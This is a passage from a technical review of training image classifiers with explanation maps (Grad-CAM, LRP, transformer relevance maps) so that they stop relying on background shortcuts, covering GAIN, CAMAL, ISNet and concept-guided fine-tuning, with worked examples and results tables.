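L_box = (1/n) × Σ {[(1 − B) ⊙ A]² + [B ⊙ (A − S)]²}

Here B is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it. The first part penalises any highlighting outside the box. A box also contains some background, so the second part compares the map inside it with S, an estimate of which pixels belong to a foreground object. For segmentation, 200 boxes raised the test score from 56.8 to 57.6 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent for 200 masks.

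Li and colleagues then tried boxes on a factory problem, where the classifier had to tell which of four ways a metal workpiece was facing. The 6,118 training images were taken in an office, but the classifier had to work on images taken inside a machine, with a different background, scale and viewpoint. On 2,059 of those machine images, an ordinary DenseNet was 42.3 per cent accurate. Guidance with 60 boxes raised this to 59.0 per cent, and with 120 boxes to 73.0 per cent.

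All three tests measured accuracy on images with new backgrounds, so they are evidence that guidance changed the networks' decisions and not only their maps. In the factory and camera tests, the viewpoint changed along with the background, so those results are harder to attribute to the background alone.

### Negative evidence and the ReLU

Bassi and colleagues got much worse results from extended GAIN with their planted triangles, circles and squares. Although they supplied masks for every training image and used the same loss weights as Li and colleagues, macro F1 on the dog photographs fell from 0.935 on the biased test to 0.100 on the deceiving test. Raising the weight of the external supervision loss as high as 10,000 did not close the gap between the two scores. Bassi and colleagues attribute the failure to two weaknesses in Grad-CAM.

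The first is the ReLU, which discards negative evidence. A background shape can help a network choose a class by lowering the scores of the others. Suppose a network gives pug, Tibetan mastiff and Pekingese a score of 1 each, so each has a probability of one third. A triangle in the background then lowers the mastiff and Pekingese scores to −3 and leaves the pug score alone. The probability of pug rises to

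e¹/(e¹ + e⁻³ + e⁻³) = 0.96

The triangle determined the prediction, but it does not appear in any of the three Grad-CAM maps. The pug score does not depend on the triangle, so the pug map is blank there. In the other two maps the triangle's contribution is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. GAIN computes maps only for the classes in the label, so it would have used only the pug map.

Bassi and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, so that negative contributions would count, and by applying the external supervision loss to the maps of all classes. Neither change improved performance on data from other sources, and the networks continued to use the background. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM has a deeper problem.

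### Spurious mapping

A deeper problem is that Grad-CAM assumes each cell in a late layer describes the corresponding position in the image. A network can learn to move background information to foreground positions before the layer that Grad-CAM uses. Bassi and colleagues call this spurious mapping.

A network with three input pixels is enough to show how it works. The foreground is position 2, so the mask is (0, 1, 0). The network has one late layer with three units, and each unit copies the pixel to the left of its own position. The first unit has no left neighbour and is always 0. The class score is the sum of the three units. For the input (1, 0, 0), the values are:

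| | Position 1 | Position 2 (foreground) | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Late units | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Its derivative with respect to each late unit is 1, so the average gradient is also 1 and the Grad-CAM map equals the late layer, (0, 1, 0). The map matches the mask exactly, so the external supervision loss is zero.

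Yet the whole score comes from the background. Setting pixel 1 to zero would reduce the score to zero, while pixel 2 is already zero and contributes nothing. The input gradient reveals the problem: it is 1 at the background pixel, so a penalty on squared input gradients in the background would also be 1.

The attention mining loss also penalises this particular network, because erasing position 2 leaves the input unchanged at (1, 0, 0) and the class keeps its score of 1. But a larger network could avoid this penalty by responding to the background cue only when the foreground is visible. The erased image would then get a low score, while the cue would still determine the answer for every normal image.

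A convolutional network can easily move information sideways. One filter can copy each value one place to the right, and a sequence of layers can carry it across the image. In VGG-16, each unit in the last convolutional layer can respond to a region 212 pixels wide, almost the full width of a 224-pixel image. In deeper networks such as ResNet101, the region can be more than 1,000 pixels wide. A unit at the centre of a late layer can therefore respond to a marker in the corner of the image.

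Ordinary training does not reward a network for moving a shortcut to a foreground position, and Bassi and colleagues report that this spurious mapping does not seem common in ordinary classifiers. Training on the Grad-CAM map does reward it, because the network can then keep both the external supervision loss and the classification loss low. If the network instead stops using the shortcut, it satisfies the external supervision loss but loses an easy way to reduce its classification loss. Grad-CAM can therefore be a reasonable guide to a network trained without it, but a misleading one after training has optimised the map.

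### Evidence from trained networks

Bassi and colleagues trained three extended GAIN networks on images with planted shapes, one each to classify dogs, faces and chest X-rays, and found signs of spurious mapping in all three. The networks' Grad-CAM maps showed no response to the shapes, but their LRP maps highlighted them clearly.

Two kinds of map can disagree for many reasons, so the test scores are stronger evidence. All three networks scored lower without the shapes and lower still when the shapes were misleading, which agrees with the LRP maps and contradicts the Grad-CAM maps. When Bassi and colleagues trained networks on LRP maps instead, the Grad-CAM and LRP maps broadly agreed. The disagreement therefore seems to come from training on Grad-CAM, not from a general difference between the two kinds of map.

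The same thing happened without planted shapes. In the networks trained to detect pneumonia and tuberculosis, the LRP maps highlighted markings near the shoulders and neck, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the lungs but not the markings.

Bassi and colleagues also tested Hierarchical Attention Mining, another method that uses masks to train on Grad-CAM maps. It produced misleading maps and showed spurious mapping as well, and its performance dropped when they removed or reversed the planted shapes. So the problem is not specific to GAIN's combination of losses.

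This evidence establishes that the maps misrepresented what the networks used, but it is less direct about why. Movement between positions is the most plausible explanation, because it follows from the networks' structure and because repairing the ReLU did not help.

It is harder to explain why extended GAIN did so well on boats and so badly on triangles. One likely reason is that the shortcut was stronger in the dog experiment, where every training image contained a shape that identified the breed perfectly. Water is a less reliable sign of a boat. Another possible reason is that Li and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which would have given it useful features for recognising objects, while Bassi and colleagues started from random parameters. Neither group varied these conditions while keeping the rest of the experiment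 fixed.

Bassi and colleagues reject two further repairs because each has a serious drawback. The first is to limit how much of the image each late unit responds to, which restricts the depth of the network. The second is to train on Grad-CAM maps from an earlier layer, where information has had less opportunity to move. The network would then have to remove the background within its first few layers, before it had done enough processing to recognise the foreground.

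### CAMAL

Grad-CAM is still in use as a training target. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, proposed a simpler loss in May 2026 that does not erase anything. The name stands for class activation map attention learning, and "class activation map" is the general term for maps like Grad-CAM. The program scales the map to values between 0 and 1, then computes its mean value inside the mask and its mean value outside:

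inside = Σ A × H / Σ H

outside = Σ A × (1 − H) / Σ (1 − H)

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (outside − inside), with the second term averaged over the batch

With λ set to 1, as Hundal and colleagues chose, a map that averages 0.8 inside the mask and 0.1 outside contributes −0.7 to the loss. Dividing the whole map by ten raises this to −0.07, so the network gains nothing by weakening the map everywhere. A penalty on the background alone also does not increase when a map covers too little of the object. When Hundal and colleagues shrank masks step by step to imitate such maps, their loss rose steadily, while a background-only penalty did not change.

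CAMAL also computes the maps faster than the usual approach, which runs a separate backward pass for each image in a batch. It adds up the class scores of all the images and runs a single backward pass on the total. This gives the same gradients as long as one image's score does not depend on another image's feature maps. Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL added at most 5 per cent to the training time of a small ResNet and between 30 and 73 per cent to that of five other networks.

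The main experiments used six networks pretrained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks, transformers and a hybrid of the two. The tasks were to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant, and to identify 37 breeds of cats and dogs and 102 kinds of flower. Hundal and colleagues split each dataset into ten parts and used each part once as the test set.

The overlap between map and mask rose from 10.8 to 67.2 per cent for the ResNet on pets, and from 7.9 to 79.9 per cent for a vision transformer (ViT). This is the same kind of score used in the segmentation tests. Large increases are unsurprising when training optimises the same map that the test measures, and a network with spurious mapping could achieve them too.

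A second test is harder to pass that way. Hundal and colleagues blanked out pixels, starting with those the map rated highest, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. In the three-pixel example, blanking out the highlighted pixel would change nothing. With CAMAL, the area under the confidence curve was 13.6 per cent smaller than without guidance, so confidence fell faster. This suggests the networks used the regions their maps highlighted. But these tasks had no planted shortcut, so spurious mapping offered much less benefit than in the experiments with triangles.

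The effect on accuracy, in per cent, was smaller and less consistent:

| Network | Ultrasound, no guidance | Ultrasound, CAMAL | Pets, no guidance | Pets, CAMAL | Flowers, no guidance | Flowers, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.1 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 90.1 | 92.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 71.9 | 83.8 | 72.8 | 81.5 | 92.6 | 93.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 83.3 | 85.6 | 83.4 | 85.6 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
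| ViT-B/16 | 70.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 93.8 |
| SwinV2-T | 85.3 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| MaxViT-T | 89.0 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

CAMAL had the higher average in 16 of the 18 comparisons. It gained about 12 points in two of them, both on ultrasound images with networks that had done poorly without guidance. Most of the other gains were below five points, and some were within the normal variation between runs.

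Hundal and colleagues also compared CAMAL with guidance from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, using CLIP's maps in place of the masks. The maps of the CLIP-guided networks overlapped the objects by at most 12.5 per cent, far less than CAMAL's, but CAMAL was more accurate in only half of the 18 comparisons. Hundal and colleagues conclude that this kind of supervision may mainly improve the maps, with more modest gains on the task itself.

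These accuracy figures come from in-distribution tests, so they can't measure how well CAMAL removes a shortcut.

Hundal and colleagues also applied the loss to networks that learn to play four scenarios based on the video game Doom. They computed the map from the network's estimate of its future reward, because a game frame has no correct label. The maps again matched the masks much better, but the increase in average game score was not statistically significant.

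## Penalising background relevance traced through the whole network

A Grad-CAM map is computed at a late layer and doesn't show how earlier layers produced the values there, so a network can use a background shortcut that the map doesn't reveal. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces relevance from the output back through every layer to the pixels. Bassi and colleagues penalise background relevance in LRP maps when training their implicit segmentation neural network (ISNet). Despite its name, an ISNet is an ordinary classifier and does not output an outline of the object.

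### The epsilon rule on one neuron

Relevance is the quantity that LRP passes back. It starts as the class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

A neuron k multiplies each input aⱼ by a weight wⱼₖ and adds up the results to get zₖ. If the neuron has relevance Rₖ and zₖ is positive, the epsilon rule gives input j the share

Rⱼ = wⱼₖaⱼ / (zₖ + ε) × Rₖ

where ε is a small constant, which Bassi and colleagues set to 0.01. An input that feeds several neurons gets a share from each, and its relevance is the sum.

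For example, suppose three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron, so that its output is 4, and the neuron has a relevance of 8. Without ε, the inputs get 6, 4 and −2, which add up to 8. With ε, they get 5.99, 3.99 and −2.00, which add up to 7.98 because the rule absorbs a little of the relevance.

ε has a much larger effect when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 to a neuron, so its output is 0.01, and its relevance is also 0.01. Without ε, the inputs receive relevance of 3 and −2.99, which are large values from a neuron that hardly affected the score. An ε of 0.01 doubles the divisor from 0.01 to 0.02, which halves both values. This reduces the noise that weakly active neurons add to the map.

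The first layer uses a different rule, LRP-zB, which accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. Under the epsilon rule, a black pixel always gets zero relevance because its value is zero, even if its blackness matters. LRP-zB can give it nonzero relevance. In preliminary tests, the ISNet worked without LRP-zB but was more accurate with it.

### From an image to a parameter update

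Training starts from random parameters and repeats six steps:

1. Draw a batch of images with their masks and labels.
2. Classify the images with the backbone.
3. Run LRP from every class score of every image. A batch of 16 images with three possible classes gives 48 maps.
4. Compute the classification loss from the labels and the map loss from the maps and masks, then combine them: total loss = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × map loss.
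5. Calculate how each parameter affects the total loss, including its effect on the LRP maps.
6. Adjust the parameters to reduce the total loss.

After each pass through the training data, the program computes the same loss on held-out images. When training ends, it keeps the parameters that gave the lowest loss on those images.

Step 5 requires a differentiable version of LRP. Bassi and colleagues built one as a second set of layers that share the classifier's parameters and can be deleted after training. Each neuron adds a constant, called a bias, to its inputs, and the bias absorbs some of the relevance before it reaches the pixels. Training could have reduced the relevance in every map by raising the biases, so Bassi and colleagues prevented the map loss from adjusting them directly.

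Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, describe how to choose the weight P without knowing the real shortcut, by planting an artificial one in the training images and picking the value that works best on held-out images without it. This is practical, although the best weight for a planted shape may not be the best for a hospital's markers. Their own values ranged from 0.7 for X-rays to 0.95 for digits.

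### The background loss

The map loss has two parts. The first penalises relevance in the background, and the program computes it in seven steps:

1. Take the absolute value of each relevance in the map, so that evidence for and against a class counts equally.
2. Divide the map by its mean value in the foreground.
3. Multiply it by 1 minus the mask, which sets the foreground to zero.
4. Pool the remaining values into a single number, r.
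5. Convert r to a number between 0 and 1 with f = r/(r + E), where E is a constant, normally 1.
6. Compute −ln(1 − f), which is the cross-entropy between f and a target of zero.
7. Average the result over all images, classes and colour channels.

Steps 5 and 6 together simplify to ln(1 + r/E). This is zero when the background has no relevance, and it rises more and more slowly as r grows.

Suppose the mean foreground relevance is 0.5, and the background covers half the image and has a relevance of 0.25 throughout. The table below shows the calculation with average pooling and E = 1. The last column repeats it with all relevance values divided by ten.

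| Quantity | Original map | Map divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean foreground relevance | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Background relevance | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Background after step 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over the whole image, r | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| f = r/(r + 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss, −ln(1 − f) | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The loss is the same in both columns because it depends on the ratio of background to foreground relevance. A network therefore can't reduce it by becoming less sensitive to the whole image, as it can with the RRR loss.

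Average pooling has a weakness when the shortcut is small. Suppose a marker covers 1 per cent of an image, has five times the mean foreground relevance, and is the only relevant part of the background. Averaging gives r = 0.05 and a loss of only 0.05. Bassi and colleagues therefore use ranked pooling, which sorts the values from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average:

r = Σ dⁱVᵢ / Σ dⁱ

Here Vᵢ is the value in place i of the ranking and d is a constant between 0 and 1. When d is 1, the result is an ordinary average, and when d is 0, only the highest value counts. At d = 0.996, one of the values Bassi and colleagues suggest trying, the marker's loss in a 224 by 224 pixel image rises to about 1.67. Lower values of d make the network more resistant to small shortcuts but can make training less stable.

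### The foreground loss

The background loss can fall in two unwanted ways. It is zero if the whole map is zero, and it falls if the foreground relevance grows while the background relevance stays the same. In the worked case, raising the mean foreground relevance from 0.5 to 5 would cut the loss from 0.22 to 0.02.

The second part of the map loss discourages both by keeping the total absolute relevance in the foreground, g, between two limits, C₁ and C₂:

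- if g is below C₁, the loss is (C₁ − g)²/C₁²
- if g is between C₁ and C₂, the loss is zero
- if g is above C₂, the loss is (g − C₂)²/C₁²

With limits of 1 and 3, for example, a total of 2 adds nothing to the loss, a total of 0.5 adds 0.25 and a total of 4 adds 1. An empty map always adds 1, however small C₁ is.

In the Faster ISNet work, Bassi and colleagues set the limits by briefly training an ordinary classifier with the same backbone and recording the mean M and standard deviation S of the total relevance in its maps. They set C₁ to M − 3S or M/5, whichever was larger, and C₂ to M + 3S or 25C₁, whichever was smaller. The upper limit can be as much as 25 times the lower one, so this loss penalises only maps with extreme totals. They also made the loss linear rather than quadratic for totals far above C₂, because the squared loss could produce enormous gradients early in training.

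The foreground loss does not specify where in the foreground the relevance should be, so an ISNet can classify a dog by its face alone. Extended GAIN instead trains its attention map to cover the whole object.

### A map for every class

The program makes a map for every class because some shortcuts, like the triangle in the earlier example, favour one class only by lowering the scores of the others. LRP records the triangle's effect as negative relevance in the maps for Tibetan mastiff and Pekingese but not in the map for pug, so a network trained on the pug map alone could keep using the triangle.

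Training takes more time and memory because each image needs one map per class. With three classes, a pass through 24,183 training images took about 1,300 seconds, compared with 240 for an ordinary DenseNet121. With about ten classes, a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory could fit only one image per batch. Beyond that, the program has to make the maps one after another, and the training time rises in proportion to the number of classes.

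### Faster ISNet

Faster ISNet removes this growth by making only one or two maps per image. Bassi and colleagues proposed three versions.

**Dual ISNet** runs LRP from all the class scores at once, but positive and negative relevance can cancel in the resulting joint map. If a triangle adds 2 to the pug score and takes 2 from the mastiff score, its joint relevance is zero. Dual ISNet therefore makes a second joint map with a rule that passes back only positive contributions, which cannot cancel. It penalises background relevance in both maps because the second ignores negative evidence.

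**Selective ISNet** makes one map, but starts it from a quantity that depends on every class score:

η = ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability of the chosen class. In the triangle example, the pug score stays at 1 while the other scores fall from 1 to −3. This raises η for pug from −0.69 to 3.31, so the triangle can now appear in the pug map. In practice, the program chooses the class with the lowest score. Its probability is rarely near one half, where η is close to zero and the map would be nearly blank.

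**Stochastic ISNet** makes an ordinary LRP map for one randomly chosen class. The highest-scoring class has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and the others share the rest equally. If every class had an equal chance, the highest-scoring class would rarely be chosen when there are many classes, and a shortcut that raises its score might go almost unpenalised.

Bassi and colleagues timed the methods on 13,932 images with a DenseNet121 backbone, varying the number of output classes from 1 to 1,000. Regardless of the number of classes, one pass through the data took 0.5 minutes for the ordinary network, 5 minutes for Selective and Stochastic ISNet and 13 minutes for Dual ISNet. At 200 passes, the Selective and Stochastic versions take about 16 hours, while the original ISNet would take 26 hours for two classes, 100 hours for ten and about 440 days for 1,000.

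To test the accuracy of the new versions, Bassi and colleagues planted a white pixel in the top row of digit images, where its position gave away the digit, and a printed number in photographs of 120 dog breeds. They also trained networks to distinguish X-rays showing COVID-19, pneumonia or healthy lungs, without planting a shortcut, and tested them on images from other hospitals. The results below are accuracy for the digits, AUC for the dogs and macro F1 for the X-rays.

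| Test | No guidance | Original ISNet | Dual | Selective | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, biased | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Digits, standard | 0.654 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Digits, deceiving | 0.124 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Dogs, biased | 1.000 | Not trained | 0.905 | 0.799 | 0.859 |
| Dogs, standard | 0.547 | Not trained | 0.905 | 0.798 | 0.857 |
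| Dogs, deceiving | 0.454 | Not trained | 0.905 | 0.799 | 0.857 |
| X-rays, other hospitals | 0.546 | 0.773 | 0.715 | 0.770 | 0.731 |

Removing or changing the planted shortcut made almost no difference to any of the guided networks. The original ISNet has no result for dogs because training it on 120 classes would have taken about two months, compared with about a day for the faster versions.

Bassi and colleagues describe the new versions as comparable to the original on X-rays. That is fair for Selective ISNet, but Dual ISNet scored 0.058 lower and Stochastic ISNet 0.042 lower, and each score had a standard deviation of only about 0.009. Selective ISNet was the strongest of the three new versions on X-rays and the weakest on dogs.

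Its weakness on dogs came partly from training that had not fully converged. Bassi and colleagues also tried penalising background relevance at several hidden layers, using masks shrunk to fit, and called this LRP deep supervision. It raised the AUC on dogs from 0.80 to 0.90 for Selective ISNet and from 0.86 to 0.89 for Stochastic ISNet, but slightly lowered it for Dual ISNet. It also roughly doubled the training time.

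### Can the background influence a score without receiving relevance?

Bassi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that training a network to remove background relevance should also remove the background's influence. A background shortcut can affect a class score only through a chain of neurons running from the pixels to the output. At each neuron in the chain, LRP divides the relevance among the inputs according to their contributions. If the shortcut influences the score, some relevance should therefore reach the shortcut.

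Penalising background relevance traced through the whole network works for the three-pixel network that illustrated spurious mapping. LRP assigns a relevance of 1 to the late unit at the foreground position, then passes that relevance back to the background pixel that the unit copied. The resulting map is (1, 0, 0), so the background loss penalises it.

However, the argument relies on approximations. Ideally, one would compare the image with a similar image whose class score is zero and divide the difference between the scores among the pixels. Finding such an image for a deep network is impractical, so LRP makes a separate linear approximation at each neuron, around a reference set of inputs. Under the epsilon rule, the reference inputs are the actual inputs multiplied by ε/(a + ε), where a is the neuron's output, so they are all zero when ε is zero.

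Bassi and colleagues state that the second reference is much closer to the actual inputs, which makes the approximation more accurate. With ε at 0.01, the second reference is much closer only for weakly active neurons. The multiplier is 0.5 for an output of 0.01, which puts the reference halfway between zero and the actual inputs, but it falls to 0.0025 for an output of 4, which leaves the reference almost at zero.

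A pixel can also influence a score without receiving any relevance. Suppose a neuron gets 3 from the dog and −4 from a triangle in the background. The sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron with an output of 0 has no relevance to pass back, so the triangle gets none, even though the output would have been 3 without it. A network could in principle use a triangle this way to switch off evidence for the wrong breeds.

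The ε term can also weaken the penalty on a shortcut. Suppose ε is 0.01, a neuron carries the shortcut with an output of 0.001, and the next layer multiplies that output by 1,000. The shortcut then adds 1 to the score, but the neuron passes back only 0.001/0.011, or 9 per cent, of its relevance.

These are constructed examples, and training may never find such solutions. On the three tasks with planted shapes, the ISNet's scores on the biased, standard and deceiving tests differed by no more than 0.005. If the network had been using them through either gap, its score should have dropped when the shapes were misleading.

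In preliminary experiments, Bassi and colleagues also trained on maps from two other LRP rules, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ, and neither made the network resistant to background shortcuts. Both rules also pass relevance back layer by layer, so tracing it through the whole network is not enough. According to Bassi and colleagues, LRP-γ ignores negative evidence and LRP-αβ lacks a justification in terms of these local approximations. That may be why they failed, but the case for the epsilon rule depends more on its test results than on the theory.

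### Replacing LRP with Gradient*Input

Bassi and colleagues tested how much of the ISNet's success was due to LRP by keeping its loss and replacing the LRP maps with Gradient*Input.

In a network whose hidden layers use only ReLU, a program can produce an epsilon-rule map by running an ordinary backward pass, except that it multiplies the gradient at each active neuron by a/(a + ε), where a is the neuron's output. It then multiplies the result by the pixel values. If ε is zero, the multiplier is 1 and the map is Gradient*Input.

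This small change makes the map smoother. In an ordinary backward pass, a neuron's multiplier jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the neuron becomes active, so a tiny change to the image that activates it causes a sudden change in the map. With ε at 0.01, the multiplier rises gradually, reaching 0.5 at an output of 0.01 and 0.91 at an output of 0.1.

The following results give macro F1 on the three tasks with planted shapes:

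| Task and backbone | Map | Biased | Standard | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dog breeds, VGG-19 | LRP | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Three dog breeds, VGG-19 | Gradient*Input | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Chest X-rays, DenseNet121 | LRP | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Chest X-rays, DenseNet121 | Gradient*Input | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
| Faces, DenseNet121 | LRP | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Faces, DenseNet121 | Gradient*Input | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.503 |

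Gradient*Input nearly matched LRP on the 19-layer network, but on the 121-layer network its map loss stayed high and unstable with every setting Bassi and colleagues tried. The X-ray network failed by still using the shapes, while the face network mostly ignored them but classified poorly.

The table alone can't separate the effect of the network from that of the task, because the experiments on dog images used one backbone and those on the other two tasks used another. But Bassi and colleagues also tried DenseNet121 on the dog images, and training with Gradient*Input failed to converge there as well. The depth or design of the network is therefore a more likely cause of the failure than the images.

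In the Faster ISNet experiments, Bassi and colleagues ran a similar test with a single Gradient*Input map for the probability of the winning class. This approach scored 0.949 on all three digit tests with an 18-layer network. With a 50-layer network on the 120 dog breeds, its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. On X-rays with DenseNet121, its macro F1 was 0.323, well below the 0.546 of a network without guidance.

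LRP-zB in the first layer is unlikely to explain the difference, since the ISNet also worked with the epsilon rule in that layer. The most plausible reason LRP training converged in deep networks is therefore ε.

In the 19-layer network, the form of the loss seems to have mattered more than the choice of map. With the same backbone and dog images, RRR, which uses an absolute penalty, scored only 0.299 on the deceiving test. Gradient*Input uses almost the same information but scored 0.545 with the ISNet's relative loss.

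## Guiding vision transformers, and masks made by other models

Most of the methods so far were designed for convolutional networks. Transformers also rely on backgrounds, but they need a different kind of explanation map. Researchers also tend to guide transformers after ordinary training rather than during it, using a small set of images whose masks often come from other models.

### Why attention weights are not an explanation

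ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more, the class token, whose final values determine the classification. The tokens pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention layer updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The weights in that average, called attention weights, are never negative and add up to 1, so a large weight looks like a sign that a patch mattered.

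But an attention weight shows only how much of a patch's information the layer mixed in, not how that information affected the output. Suppose the class token puts a weight of 0.8 on a patch of grass and 0.2 on a patch of dog, and the dog score is 0 times the first weight plus 5 times the second. The score is 1, and all of it comes from the dog patch, yet a map of the weights shows mostly grass. The map would also be the same for every class, because the network computes its attention weights once per image.

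Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight corrects both problems. In this example the gradients are 0 and 5, so the products are 0 and 1, which are the true contributions.

A full map also has to combine many layers, each with several sets of weights, called heads. The map that Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) use in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* first computes one matrix per layer:

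Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A holds the attention weights, ∇A holds their gradients, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. A second matrix, R, records how relevant each patch is to each token. It starts as the identity matrix, in which every token depends only on itself, and changes at each layer:

R ← R + ĀR

After the last layer, the row of R for the class token is the explanation map.

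In a standard transformer, information moves between patches only through attention, so a map that follows attention through every layer should leave less room for spurious mapping than a Grad-CAM map from one late layer. But the method sets negative values to zero, so its map can miss negative evidence, as Grad-CAM does.

### Fine-tuning a finished transformer

Training a large transformer from the start with a guidance loss was too expensive for Chefer and colleagues, so they fine-tuned networks that others had already trained on ImageNet. They used three images from each of 500 classes, 1,500 in all, and passed through them 50 times. The loss has three terms:

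- a background term, the mean squared relevance outside the mask, with a weight of 2
- a foreground term, the mean squared difference between the relevance inside the mask and 1, with a weight of 0.3
- a classification term, the cross-entropy between the network's output and the class it already predicts.

The total loss is 0.8 times the two map terms plus 0.2 times the classification term. The foreground weight is small because a target of 1 everywhere would make the network less likely to concentrate on the most informative parts of an object. The classification term raises the network's confidence in its own prediction, right or wrong, so fine-tuning needs no labels.

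Chefer and colleagues tested seven transformers on images unlike the training set. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied positions and against varied backgrounds. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. The comparison included RRR and GradMask, which also penalises background gradients. The automatic masks came from TokenCut, a method that finds the main object using a transformer trained without labels. Accuracy for ViT-B, in per cent, was:

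| Test images | No guidance | GradMask | RRR | Relevance maps, human masks | Relevance maps, automatic masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 24.1 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 | 36.7 | 38.1 | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 35.8 |

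Fine-tuning with human masks raised the seven networks' average accuracy by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.8 on the ImageNet validation set. Automatic masks did about as well, with changes of +6.1, +5.0 and −0.5. The gains were similar for the 500 classes not used in fine-tuning, so the networks had not simply memorised where to look for particular objects.

These test sets differ from ImageNet in more than their backgrounds, so the gains do not directly measure background reliance. Two details suggest that lower reliance on backgrounds contributed to the gains. The gains were smallest on art and sketches, which often have a plain background or none. Removing the background term cut ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1 to 19.1 per cent, whereas removing the foreground term left it unchanged.

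The lead over RRR is harder to interpret. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with the true labels, which RRR also uses, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell to 21.5 per cent. About half of the 5.2-point lead therefore came from the classification term rather than the map. They also had trouble finding settings that worked for the two older methods, whose input gradients are less stable in transformers.

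### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning

An object mask treats every part of a bird as equally useful, although the beak and wings may identify it better than the rest of its outline. In March 2026, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replaced object masks with masks of named parts and features. They build these masks without human annotation:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, proposes visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird.
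2. GroundedSAM, which outlines whatever a text prompt names, looks for each concept in 30 images of the class.
3. A filter drops concepts that appear in fewer than 15 per cent of those images. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes.
4. GroundedSAM outlines the remaining concepts in each training image, and the mask is the union of the outlines.

The explanation map comes from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that passes relevance back through the attention layers and the small networks between them. Elisha and colleagues chose it because LRP maps divide up the output score itself. However, their formula for the attention step divides relevance in proportion to the attention weights alone. On its own, that step would assign 80 per cent of the relevance to the grass in the earlier example.

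With Φ for the relevance of a patch, scaled between 0 and 1, the map loss is

0.5 × average of −log Φ inside the mask + 1.2 × average of −log(1 − Φ) outside it

The total loss is 0.8 times this plus 0.2 times the same classification term that Chefer and colleagues used. A logarithmic loss penalises extreme errors more heavily than a squared loss. A concept patch with a relevance of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the first average before weighting, whereas it would add 0.98 under a squared loss.

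Fine-tuning again used 1,500 images. The tests covered the same four unusual image sets and SI-Score, a synthetic set in which objects vary in location, rotation and size. SI-Score allows the fullest comparison with earlier methods. Below, "object masks" refers to the method of Chefer and colleagues, with human and then automatic masks. RRDA uses explanation maps to choose how to alter training images. DINOv2 is a transformer first trained without labels. The figures are percentage accuracy.

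| Network and test | No guidance | GradMask | RRR | RRDA | Object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, location | 34.3 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 38.5 | 39.0 / 38.5 | 39.2 |
| ViT-B, rotation | 40.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 50.7 | 51.7 / 50.3 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B, size | 55.3 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 62.7 | 62.5 / 61.3 | 63.2 |
| DINOv2, location | 35.1 | 36.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 / 38.2 | 39.1 |
| DINOv2, rotation | 41.1 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 50.4 | 49.6 / 48.2 | 51.9 |
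| DINOv2, size | 56.0 | 58.3 | 59.9 | 62.9 | 61.7 / 61.2 | 63.0 |

Concept guidance ranked first every time, and did so again with the two other networks tested, one of them convolutional. It beat no guidance by 4 to 12 points, but it beat the best earlier method by at most 1.6 points and usually by less than 0.5. On the other test sets, standard deviations over five choices of training classes ranged from 0.14 to 0.82 points, so many of the leads over earlier methods are too small to mean much.

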